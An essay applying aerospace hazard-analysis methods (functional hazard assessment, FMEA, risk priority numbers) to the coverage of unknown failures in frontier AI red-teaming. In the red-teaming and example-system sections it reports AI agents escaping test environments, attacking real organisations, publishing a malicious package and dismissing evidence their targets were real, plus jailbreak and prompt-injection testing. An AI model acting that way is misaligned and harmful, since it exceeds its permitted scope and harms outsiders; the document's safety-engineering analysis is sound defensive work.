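# Aerospace hazard analysis and the coverage of unknown failures in frontier AI red-teaming

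## How aerospace hazard analysis and AI red-teaming work

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering where engineers work out how a system could hurt someone, ideally before it enters service. Aircraft makers have done this in a documented, step-by-step way for decades, and must do it to get an airliner certified. Red-teaming is a newer practice in artificial intelligence, with roots in computer security. People deliberately try to make an AI system behave harmfully, before or after its release, so that the developer can fix the problems they find. Frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, now undergo a lot of red-teaming.

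Aerospace hazard analysis and AI red-teaming both produce a list of things that can go wrong. Aerospace engineers build their list with systematic methods, while a red team's list depends heavily on what its members thought to try. This raises the questions of whether aerospace methods could organise the search for AI failures, and whether such a search would give good evidence that few serious failures remain undiscovered.

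### Hazards, failures and risk

A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm, whether or not any part has failed. Ice on a runway is a hazard. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) current guidance on the safety of airliner systems, defines a failure more narrowly, as an occurrence that stops a component from functioning as intended. This includes a part doing the wrong thing as well as a part doing nothing. A failure mode is a way of failing, so a valve that can stick open or stick shut has two failure modes. Mistakes by crew, mechanics or designers are called errors. An error can cause a failure, but the FAA does not count it as one.

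Severity is how bad a hazard's effects would be. Risk combines severity with probability, so a hazard with severe effects may carry little risk if it almost never arises.

The FAA's guidance is based on failure conditions and does not define "hazard" or "risk". A failure condition affects the airplane or the people in or near it, and is caused at least partly by a failure or error. Engineers assess it by taking into account the phase of flight, bad weather and outside events. The definition excludes hazards that arise when everything works as designed and nobody has made a mistake.

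### From a list of functions to a certified airplane

Two documents from the standards body SAE International describe the usual sequence of steps in civil aviation. ARP 4754B covers developing aircraft and systems, and ARP 4761A covers assessing their safety. The FAA accepts their methods as one way to meet its rules, though manufacturers may propose others. *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a paper by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center, explains how the steps fit together.

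The sequence begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the airplane has to do before they decide how it will do it. For each function, they ask how it could fail and what would happen as a result. They record each failure in a table with the phase of flight, the effects and any mitigation. They do this for the whole airplane and then for each system.

Thrust reversers, for example, slow an airplane after landing by redirecting engine thrust forward. They might fail to deploy on the runway, or they might deploy unintentionally in flight, which is clearly worse and is the subject of an FAA advisory circular. Engineers assign each of these failure conditions to one of five severity classes, and the class determines how often the condition is allowed to occur.

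| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed probability, in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | On the order of $10^{-3}$ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of $10^{-5}$ or less |
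| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | On the order of $10^{-7}$ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | On the order of $10^{-9}$ or less |

The FAA's current guidance gives the figure for catastrophic conditions as one in a billion flight hours. It was issued on 30 August 2024, three days after the rule behind it, *System Safety Assessments* (2024). A second requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is, with very narrow exceptions. The FAA also treats several failures as a single failure if nobody can show that they are independent.

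A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 50,000 hours would log 50 million hours in total. A condition right at the limit would occur an average of 0.05 times over the life of the whole fleet. No manufacturer can demonstrate such a low rate by flying prototypes, so most of the evidence has to come from analysis.

The number has an odd history, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s the British regulator was certifying Concorde, and put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a budget of $10^{-7}$ per hour for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard to check the total looked onerous and impractical. So the regulator assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal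 share:

$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

The hundred is an assumed number of failure conditions. A condition that nobody has listed gets no share of the budget and no analysis, so nothing in the method limits how often it occurs. However, the FAA doesn't rely on this derivation. It keeps the old values because airplanes designed this way have had an acceptable service record, and it warns that a calculated probability that meets $10^{-9}$ is not enough if experience shows that the condition can occur.

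After the functional hazard assessment, engineers carry out a preliminary system safety assessment to check whether a proposed design can meet these targets. Suppose the designers of the reverser propose two locks to keep it closed in flight. The analysts ask whether one event, such as a damaged cable, could release both, and they use the answer to set requirements for the parts. Once the design is final, the system safety assessment uses test results and failure rates for the actual components to verify that the system meets its requirements. An aircraft safety assessment then combines the results for all the systems, because conditions that are minor individually can be catastrophic together.

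Mbaye and colleagues point out that the functional hazard assessment determines the safety requirements, the hazards that later analyses examine and the rigour of the testing. If engineers do it badly, they can test a system thoroughly against the wrong requirements and end up with an unsafe system. Yet ARP 4761A mostly prescribes which columns the table must have and gives little help in identifying the functions, and different experts often come up with different ones. The problem is worse for novel autonomous aircraft, because nobody has yet built up expertise about what goes wrong with them. The FAA relies on "experienced engineering judgment" and early discussion with the regulator for completeness. Nobody estimates, at any step, how many failure conditions the assessment has missed.

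### What red teams do

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes a red team as a group that simulates an adversary's attacks to help the defenders. Aviation safety assessment, by contrast, deals with accidents, and the FAA's definition of an external event explicitly excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. AI red teams look for ways that people could misuse the model and ways that the model could cause harm no user asked for.

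In a 2025 paper, Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teams have been too informal. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on the older practice of cybersecurity red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, which is the planning done before any attack. This stage is the closest thing in red-teaming to a hazard analysis. Red-teaming campaigns have grown a good deal since 2025, but the paper identifies the gap that aerospace methods might fill.

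OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is an example of current practice. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its own attacks on the model and also brought in outside groups, including the security firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by AI systems.

The simplest target is a model in a chat window. The attacker tries to jailbreak it by finding wording that gets it to help with something it should refuse, such as building a weapon. People do this by hand, and other AI models now do it automatically. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, produced many of the prompts in a fixed collection of jailbreaks that the company runs against its models. Half of the prompts came from a different attacker that played no part in Astra's training, to test whether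 the model's defences carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Other automated attackers hold a whole conversation and change tactics as the model replies. OpenAI scores these tests over a set number of attempts. If the attacker gets ten attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them.

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running commands or using a web browser. This gives attackers more to target, and a red team has to examine what the agent does as well as what it writes. In one common attack, indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read while doing a legitimate task. Gray Swan ran 1,810 such attacks against Astra and estimated an average 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

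Testers can also leave out the attacker and watch what the agent does under pressure. The UK institute gave Astra hard, simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra launched attacks outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Other AI models simulated every response, so no real system was at risk. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behavior.

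A red-teaming campaign produces transcripts of successful attacks and success rates for particular kinds of attack. A transcript is stronger evidence than a row in a hazard table because it records harmful behaviour that occurred, at least under test conditions. The developer then retrains the model or adds safeguards, and keeps the successful attacks for later use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company re-running jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure they still fail.

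Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the firm's results, covers 19 public competitions since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models. In the November 2026 competition, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant.

### The example system

The example from here on is a small cybersecurity test with five parts. An AI agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Software called the tool interface carries out the agent's commands on a test network of a few machines and returns the results. In a briefing, the testers give the agent its task and tell it that all its targets are simulated. A human supervisor reads the log of commands and can stop the run. The harm to prevent is a break-in at a computer owned by someone outside the test.

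The earlier terms apply fairly well here. A tool interface garbling a command is a failure. Someone entering a wrong network setting that leaves a path to the internet open is an error, though every part may still work as configured. The resulting hazard is that the agent can reach real computers while its briefing describes them all as simulated.

The example is based on real incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises of this kind. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the models had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on the public registry for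 Python, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July. The supervisor in the example is invented, but Anthropic listed live monitoring of the logs among the measures that would have exposed the problem sooner.

Anthropic at first put most of the blame on the test set-up. By the time it published a fuller assessment in September, it had found a fourth incident. It had also changed its mind about the models, concluding that they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

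When Mythos 5 launched in June, Anthropic reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, which includes deception and help with misuse. SecurityWeek reported that outside hackers had spent more than 1,000 hours testing the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the public version of the same underlying model, without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all the safeguards. The hackers were looking for ways to misuse the model, so they were unlikely to find that an agent might go outside a badly sealed test. The pre-release tests of the model's own conduct did not reveal this problem either. Anthropic had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. It has since added one, and thinks that other gaps probably remain.

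OpenAI had an incident of its own in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It then built a test that gave models the same kind of opportunity, with planted targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these targets in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI added that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every such boundary in the real world. The test was also designed for a failure the company already knew about. If the testers of the example system try every attack they can think of and find nothing new, what have they learned about the failures nobody thought of?

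## What counts as an unanticipated hazard

The phrase "failures nobody thought of" is vague because it doesn't specify who looked for failures, what method they used or when they stopped. Changing any of these can change which failures count as unanticipated. A failure missing from a team's hazard list may already be known to a technician in the same building.

Aerospace has no single rule for separating the hazards that analysis can find from those it can't. The closest it has are two distinctions that divide hazards differently. One is in guidance from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, and the other is from NASA work on the risk of losing a spacecraft and its crew. The car industry's own distinction is a useful comparison because engineers designed it for systems that can do harm without breaking.

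### What a list of functions leaves out

EUROCONTROL's guidance is about air traffic operations, so it covers controllers, pilots and procedures as well as radar and radios. The basic method is again the functional hazard assessment, which analysts carry out using about two dozen prompt words from *Identification of Failure Modes, External Events and Hazards*, one part of the guidance. The prompts include total loss, delayed operation, misdirection of data, "misheard" and "used beyond intent". For example, applying "delayed operation" to the function of warning a controller about an aircraft on the runway gives a warning that comes too late. The analysts then work through a list of external events in the same way. The guidance warns that the prompts may not be exhaustive, and that people find it much easier to think of mistakes during operation than flaws introduced earlier, in design or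 maintenance.

EUROCONTROL calls the hazards that this procedure can find "functionally imaginable". It calls hazards "functionally unimaginable" if the procedure tends to miss them but other methods, mainly brainstorming with people who do the job, may find them. A diagram in the guidance also shows a region for hazards that are simply unimaginable, which the guidance has no method for finding.

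*Guidelines for the identification of hazards* (De Jong, 2004) defines functionally unimaginable hazards as those that are hard or impossible to find in functional sessions. EUROCONTROL hired NLR, the Dutch national aerospace laboratory, to produce the report because it felt its own guidance did not cover these hazards properly. It later adopted much of the text as official guidance, under the title *Identification of Hazards*. Both documents often shorten the term to "unimaginable", which is misleading because an experienced pilot may easily imagine such a hazard.

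A systematic method can miss these hazards, according to de Jong, partly because a system can create a hazard by working well. Controllers may come to depend too much on a reliable alerting system, and a function that helps in most circumstances may get in the way in others. Nothing has failed in either case, so asking how each function could fail will not reveal the problem. Other hazards have nothing to do with the functions under study, such as when a pilot loses track of what is going on while every part of the air traffic system works perfectly.

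Some hazards are linked to a functional failure, but only remotely. After an accident, investigators can trace the harm back to a function that failed. Foreseeing the accident from the function is much harder, because the same failure could lead to many other outcomes.

The list of functions may also be incomplete. Some functions are implicit, and people recognise them only after they fail. De Jong adds that it is hard to describe everything controllers and pilots do to keep an operation safe as a set of functions, and that a complete description might be too complex. The problem is worse for a general-purpose AI model, because its users keep finding new uses for it.

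The cybersecurity test has an implicit function of this sort. The test network's obvious function is to host the machines that the agent attacks. It also has to keep the agent's traffic away from everyone else's machines, but a team could easily leave this function off the list if the network had always performed it. If the function is listed, applying the prompt "total loss" to it identifies the hazard. If it isn't, the analysts might still find the hazard through "misdirection of data", if someone asked how far a misdirected command could travel. The briefing can cause trouble by working well, because when the network is open, an agent is more dangerous if it believes the briefing.

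### The runway crossing

Some years before the 2004 report, the air traffic service provider at a large airport asked NLR to assess a plan for taxiing aircraft across a runway in use. The airport was building a new runway far from the gates, and the shortest route to it crossed another runway that would often be in use at the same time. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, advises against such crossings in principle, so the planners proposed two safeguards. A single runway controller would be responsible for all traffic on or near the crossed runway and would communicate with it directly. An alerting system would issue a warning if a taxiing aircraft or a vehicle entered certain zones around that runway during a take-off or landing.

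NLR collected about 100 hazards from two brainstorming sessions and a search of hazard and incident databases. A good share came from the databases, but these were generally vaguer and less relevant than the ones from the sessions. De Jong picked nine examples and listed them starting with those most closely related to the functioning of the air traffic system.

| Example hazards | How analysts could find them, in de Jong's judgement |
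|---|---|
| 1. The alerting system reacts too late or not at all. 2. It gives a nuisance alert, for instance because of bird-control work. | A functional session would undoubtedly find them. |
| 3. A pilot misunderstands the controller and takes off by mistake. 4. The controller responds badly to an alert. 5. A pilot is on the wrong radio frequency. | Safety analysts could think of them unaided. |
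| 6. The controller misuses the alerting system to move traffic faster. | Functional assessments increasingly cover routine violations like this. |
| 7. A pilot sees that the required wait behind the previous take-off is over, and goes without clearance. 8. A pilot on the wrong frequency eventually takes off without instructions. 9. A pilot gets lost on complicated taxiways and strays onto the runway. | Pilots and controllers find them easily, but a functional analysis would struggle to. |

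The largest risks came from hazards like the last three. Even perfect performance by the alerting system and the runway controller would not have reduced these risks significantly. An alert does little good if the controller can't reach the pilot because the pilot is on the wrong frequency. Better crossing procedures would not necessarily help the lost pilot either, who may not have meant to cross the runway at all.

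A purely functional assessment would have set reliability targets for the alerting system, and the engineers might have met them at great expense without reducing the most serious risks. The planners later developed an operation without the alerting system. It had fewer crossings, simpler taxiways, different crossing procedures and measures to keep pilots on the right frequency.

This is only one case, from the laboratory that developed the brainstorming method. De Jong gives no figures for the risks, and the table's right-hand column is a judgement about what a functional session would have found. The case therefore does not establish that surprising hazards are usually the worst ones, but it does show that a method can miss serious hazards and that improving the parts it covers may do nothing about them.

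The case of the pilot who took off without instructions came from an incident database, but it was unclear how it could have happened. A hazard that has already occurred can therefore still be hard to derive from a list of functions and hard to explain.

### Unknown and underappreciated risks

NASA's distinction between unknown and underappreciated risks comes from the way it calculates risk. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the ways a mission could end in disaster, estimate how likely each one is and add up the results. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, look at why these totals come out too low. A risk is unknown if nobody knew of it when the engineers built the model. It is underappreciated if people knew of it but did not fully understand its importance, so the model may include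 it but rate it far too low.

In symbols, let $L$ be the set of scenarios in the model, $\hat{p}_i$ the probability that the engineers give to scenario $i$, and $p_i$ its actual probability. If all the probabilities are small, the total risk is roughly

$$\sum_{i \in L} \hat{p}_i \;+\; \sum_{i \in L} (p_i - \hat{p}_i) \;+\; \sum_{j \notin L} p_j .$$

The engineers report the first sum. Large positive terms in the middle sum are underappreciated risks, and the last sum consists of risks missing from the model. A better search for hazards shrinks the last sum but not the middle one.

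The two Space Shuttle disasters belong in the middle sum. Challenger broke up in 1986 after hot gas leaked past rubber seals called O-rings. Columbia was lost in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch. People already knew that O-rings could fail at low temperatures and that foam could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the underestimates to overconfidence after earlier successes and to poor validation, such as the failure to properly check models of foam damage over the full range of flight conditions. They also think the Shuttle had relatively few unknown risks, because much of its technology was mature and its new features had been tested extensively.

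Their examples from nuclear power are closer to unknown risks. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 happened mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor that the leading risk study of the day had left out of its estimate. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators took actions that no existing risk analysis covered. The authors count Fukushima as a known risk, but concede that others would call it underappreciated. With only one accident of its type, no one can rule out that it was an extremely rare event whose probability had been correctly estimated as low, so the right label can remain in dispute even after the accident.

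Benjamin and colleagues draw a parallel with human error that also applies well to AI agents. An error of omission is a failure to do something the system requires. Analysts can list these by going through the procedure, though they used to get the probabilities wrong. An error of commission is doing a required task incorrectly or doing something nobody asked for. Analysts usually don't anticipate these, and the results are hard to predict. In the cybersecurity test, a supervisor who forgets to check the log commits an error of omission. An agent that publishes a malicious package on a public registry, as Claude Mythos 5 did, is doing something much more like an error of commission, which analysts would not find by listing the supervisor's duties.

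### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

An automatic braking system can mistake a road sign for a car even when it has no faults. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards like this, where the specification or the technology is inadequate for the situation. A separate standard covers faults. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, so it has no direct counterpart to jailbreaks.

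The standard sorts scenarios, meaning the ways in which a situation on the road can unfold. In the preliminary version, ISO (2019) used four areas: known safe, known unsafe, unknown unsafe and unknown safe. The 2022 edition replaced "unsafe" with "hazardous". As Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, explain, a hazardous scenario is one that causes hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. ("SOTIF" is the standard's abbreviation for safety of the intended functionality.)

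Engineers try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas. When they discover an unknown hazardous scenario, they move it to the known hazardous area, then improve the system or restrict its use until the scenario is safe. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) applies this process to navigation software in a simulator. If the software breaks a safety limit, the simulator flags the scenario as unknown and unsafe, and the engineers then reclassify it as known. But flagging a scenario already makes it known, so the "unknown" label is immediately out of date, and nobody can identify a scenario that is currently in the unknown hazardous area.

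Under the 2019 text, engineers had to shrink the area of unknown hazardous scenarios as far as possible "with an acceptable level of effort". The 2022 edition is stricter and limits the risk instead of the workload. According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, developers now have to demonstrate with sufficient confidence that the remaining risk from these scenarios meets set criteria. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, but a single common scenario may carry more risk than a thousand rare ones. Counting discoveries is therefore not enough, and the standard calls for statistical testing.

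Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's own example, an emergency braking system that may brake unnecessarily. The risk is acceptable if the system does this no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Developers can test this by driving long distances and counting the unnecessary braking events, without knowing in advance what will trigger them. This limits the risk from scenarios that nobody has listed, but the distances can become impractical for more automated vehicles, and Betschinske and colleagues found no alternative that could fully replace test driving. The calculation also has to be done separately for each hazardous behaviour, so a behaviour that nobody has identified gets no target, just as an unlisted failure condition gets no share of the aviation risk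 budget.

Birkemeyer and colleagues note that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides no way to measure the size of the hazardous set. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points to a more basic assumption, that developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. That assumption seems a poor fit for general-purpose AI models.

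The car standard's focus on scenarios is still useful for thinking about red-teaming. Helping someone build a weapon is a known hazardous behaviour. Each wording that gets a model to do it is a scenario, and most of these are unknown until an attacker finds them. Much red-teaming is a search for new scenarios that lead to harms the developer has already named.

### Three hard cases

EUROCONTROL sorts hazards by whether one particular method can find them. NASA's categories depend on whether the risk model includes a hazard and how well people understood that hazard. The car standard's categories depend on what someone knows about a scenario. The differences appear in cases that are hard to classify.

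| Case | EUROCONTROL | NASA | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert knew of the hazard but nobody recorded it | Depends on whether the functions would lead to it | Unknown as far as the risk model goes | Unclear, since the definitions do not specify whose knowledge counts |
| Someone listed the hazard and then dismissed it | Found | Underappreciated, if it was serious | Known |
| Nobody could have described the hazard | Wholly unimaginable | Unknown | Unknown |

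Hazards that someone knows about but nobody records are probably common. *Identification of Hazards* warns that some pilots and controllers mention a hazard only if they think the risk is significant, and that these quick mental assessments are unreliable. Suppose the engineer who set up the test network knows that its firewall resets to an open setting after a power cut, but doesn't mention it because she has never seen a power cut during a test. The hazard stays off the team's list, so it gets no test and no safeguard. It makes sense to count it as unanticipated by the team even though she knew about it, but the remedy is to talk to her rather than to devise a cleverer method.

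A hazard that someone listed and dismissed does not count as unanticipated here. Both Shuttle disasters arose from dangers that people had already recognised, so a team could correctly claim to have found nearly all the hazards and still have an unsafe system. But analysts have to dismiss most of what a good brainstorm produces, and they are usually right to do so. People usually call a hazard "underappreciated" only after an accident. Before then, the team has only a low rating and whatever evidence supports it, so that evidence needs checking as carefully as the list of hazards.

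Hazards that nobody could have described are the hardest to identify. Giving an example means describing the hazard, and it is then hard to show that nobody could have described it earlier. Three Mile Island lay partly outside the risk model of its time, but people could have imagined a control room without the right instruments. The category is a sensible reminder that every method may miss something, but it can't be used for counting hazards because nobody can verify which ones belong in it.

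### Relative to a method, a team and a date

"Unanticipated" therefore has to mean missing from the list that a particular team made, with a particular method, by a particular date. The runway crossing shows why the method matters. EUROCONTROL's prompt words now include "misunderstood" and "violation of operation". The first leads fairly directly to the pilot who misunderstands the controller, and the second to the controller who misuses the alerting system. The hazards did not change, but the longer list of prompts made them easier to identify from a list of functions. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* similarly says that STPA, a method that looks for unsafe interactions between working parts, can reveal early in development "unknown unknowns" that engineers used to find only in operation. That makes sense only if "unknown" means unknown to the older methods.

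The hazards a team finds depend partly on its members' expertise. Pilots easily come up with hazards that safety analysts would struggle to derive. In *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, McCormick, Graydon and colleagues argue that following aviation's standard procedures is not enough to make an aircraft safe, because the procedures rely on people who have spent careers studying what goes wrong. Such experience is scarce for novel designs, and AI red teams have had only a few years to build it. The order of work can also affect what a team finds. De Jong advises against brainstorming with people who have just done a functional session, because they tend to get stuck on functional hazards.

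Whether a hazard counts as unanticipated depends partly on the date. ISO notes that developers may or may not know of an insufficiency "at a given point in the system lifecycle". When Mythos 5 launched in June, Anthropic did not yet have its exercise that mixes signs of simulation and reality, so a hazard that was unanticipated then is now on the list of known hazards.

Coverage is the share of some stated set that a team has examined. A team cannot state the set of hazards missing from its own list, because discovering a hazard removes it from that set. No list of tests could therefore support a developer's claim to have covered a model's unanticipated hazards.

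A narrower claim, that a particular team did not anticipate a hazard, can be tested. The testers of the example system could finish, date and lock their hazard list. A second team with a different background and method would then search for hazards without seeing the list. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the first list has 40 hazards and the second team finds 12, of which 9 are already on the list. The first team did not anticipate the other three, which proves that its list had gaps. If the second team found nothing new, the strength of that evidence would depend heavily on how different the two teams were. Two groups of security specialists could agree completely because both were looking for attackers, and both could miss the hazard of an agent breaking into a real company while following its instructions.

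## Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a long-established way of making the kind of list those two teams would compare. Analysts break a system into parts on paper, ask how each part could fail, and work out the effects. Unlike a functional hazard assessment, FMEA usually starts from the parts and works upward, so analysts need at least an outline of the design. Engineers have applied it to the Space Shuttle and to American nuclear power plants (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). The current standard, SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), also covers software and processes.

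FMEA is usefully stricter than open-ended red-teaming because analysts can't skip a part that looks dull. It also gives them a number for ranking the failures they find, but that number is much less reliable than it looks.

### Filling in the worksheet

Analysts list the parts of the system, or the steps of a process, and write down what each is supposed to do. Then they ask how each could fail to do it; a bearing may crack, for example. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the rest of the usual procedure, in which the analysts look for the causes of each failure, trace its effects both locally and on the wider system, rate it and propose a remedy.

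Some teams brainstorm the failure modes for each part. Others apply the same short list to every part, which is more tedious but makes gaps easier to spot. The list for the cybersecurity test might have four modes: the part does nothing, acts too late, does the wrong thing or does more than it should. Here are five rows of the resulting worksheet, with illustrative ratings.

| Part | Failure mode | Local effect | Wider effect | S | O | D | S × O × D |
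|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test network | Does more than it should: lets traffic out to the internet | The agent's commands can reach outside machines | The agent may break into a stranger's computer | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Tool interface | Does the wrong thing: cuts off long results | The agent misses information about its target | The agent fails tasks it could have done, so the testers underrate it | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
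| Agent | Does more than it should: acts outside its task | Commands go to machines that nobody assigned | Possible harm to outsiders | 8 | 4 | 5 | 160 |
| Supervisor | Acts too late: reads the log after the run | Nobody stops the agent | Any break-in lasts longer | 7 | 6 | 3 | 126 |
| Briefing | Does the wrong thing: gives a wrong address | The agent attacks the wrong machine | None on a sealed network, a break-in on an open one | 7 | 2 | 4 | 56 |

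Each rating runs from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence (O) is how likely the failure is. Confusingly, a high detectability (D) rating means that people will probably miss the failure. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which is about radiotherapy, defines detectability as the likelihood that a failure "will remain undetected". The summary by Rismani and colleagues reverses the scale, so that it runs from least to most likely to be detected. A team that followed this summary literally would rank the most easily noticed failures higher.

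The briefing's row shows a limit of FMEA, which considers failures one at a time. A wrong address does no harm unless the network is also open, and engineers generally use fault trees to analyze such combinations.

### The risk priority number

To rank the rows, the team multiplies the three ratings. The result is the risk priority number, or RPN:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D.$$

The risk priority number (RPN) ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team normally starts with the highest. In the worksheet, the open network and the faulty tool interface tie at 192. A team that looked only at the RPN would treat them as equally urgent, even though the open network could lead to a crime against a stranger and the faulty interface produces a disappointing test score.

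Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, use the same two sets of ratings to criticise the RPN, drawing on earlier work by the engineer John Bowles. If both severity ratings rise by one point, the interface's RPN rises to 256 and the network's to only 216. The team would now fix the interface first, although the network is still far more dangerous.

The problem is that the ratings show order but not how far apart the levels are. On the PTCOG report's scales, raising either occurrence or detectability from 1 to 2 doubles the RPN. But the change in occurrence means that a failure is twice as likely (0.02% instead of 0.01%), while the change in detectability means that people are 20 times as likely to miss it (0.2% instead of 0.01%).

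Ties are common too, because the thousand possible sets of ratings produce only 120 different products. There are 24 ways to get 72. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) includes two of them in a worksheet for an AI system that plans radiotherapy. Staff not fully understanding their training or procedures scored 9 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 1 for detectability. Importing an outdated draft of a treatment plan scored 6, 2 and 6.

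Aviation gives severity far more weight than the risk priority number (RPN) does. In the FAA's table, the allowed probability is 100 times lower for a catastrophic condition than for a hazardous one, whereas raising a severity rating from 9 to 10 increases the RPN by only about 11%. It makes more sense to read the severity, occurrence and detection ratings separately and start with the severe failures, whatever their RPN.

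A team can also lower the RPN without making the system much safer. Suppose the testers install an alarm for traffic leaving the test network and lower the failure's detectability rating from 8 to 2, which reduces the RPN from 192 to 48. The network is just as likely to be open as before, and an agent might do serious damage before anyone responds to the alarm. Shebl and colleagues warn that teams may work to reduce the RPN instead of preventing the failures.

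### What a finished worksheet covers

The cybersecurity test has five parts and the short list has four modes, so a full worksheet has 20 pairings. The team can examine all 20 and truthfully report 100% coverage. In general, with $m$ parts and $n$ modes,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{pairings examined}}{m \times n}.$$

FMEA can cover every pairing of a listed part with a listed mode, but nothing outside those two lists. For instance, the five parts don't include the outside firm that sets up the network. If the team adds it, a previously complete worksheet has four empty rows. In Anthropic's incidents, the network was open because of a misunderstanding with such a firm. The worksheet also has no natural place for hazards that arise when every part does its job.

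A completed pairing may still leave many failures unexamined. "The agent does the wrong thing" is one row, but it includes almost everything a red team looks for, and an analyst could write down one example, rate it and move on. Vague modes make full coverage easy to reach but nearly meaningless. The team learns more from narrow modes, but these leave larger gaps between them. The value of a claim of complete coverage therefore depends on the lists behind it, so anyone assessing the claim needs to see them.

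### Two hospital teams, one process

The best evidence about how complete FMEA failure lists are comes from hospitals. In 2009, two teams of staff from two large teaching hospitals in the same English National Health Service trust carried out separate FMEAs of prescribing, giving and monitoring the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team divided the process into five main steps and listed 50 failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists.

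Together the teams found 83 failures, and each missed 33 that the other found. Their ratings also differed markedly, so they set different priorities. FMEA seems to have helped them divide up the process much more than it helped them imagine what could go wrong. A hospital that hired only one of the teams would have received a worksheet that looked complete but gave no sign of the 33 failures it was missing.

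Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' findings with incidents that staff had reported to the trust between January 2006 and January 2009. Of 52 reports about the two drugs, 22 were suitable for the comparison after the researchers excluded cases such as those involving children or patients on dialysis. Thirteen of the 22 incidents were of types that the teams had listed. The nine (41%) that the teams had not listed were seven omitted doses and two prescriptions that gave the wrong route for the drug.

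The 41% is a share of incidents, not of failure modes. Only two kinds of failure were missing, but one was the most common in the reports. With only 22 incidents, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 61% even if the sample were random. It was not random, because staff report only a small part of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which reporting systems caught about 6% of the adverse events that researchers found by reviewing patient records.

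An omitted dose is a simple failure to find: it results from applying the failure mode "does nothing" to the step "give the dose". The standard steps that the teams followed did not include a fixed list of failure modes, and a team using such a list would probably have caught this failure. The teams would also have caught it by checking the incident database, since these omissions had already happened.

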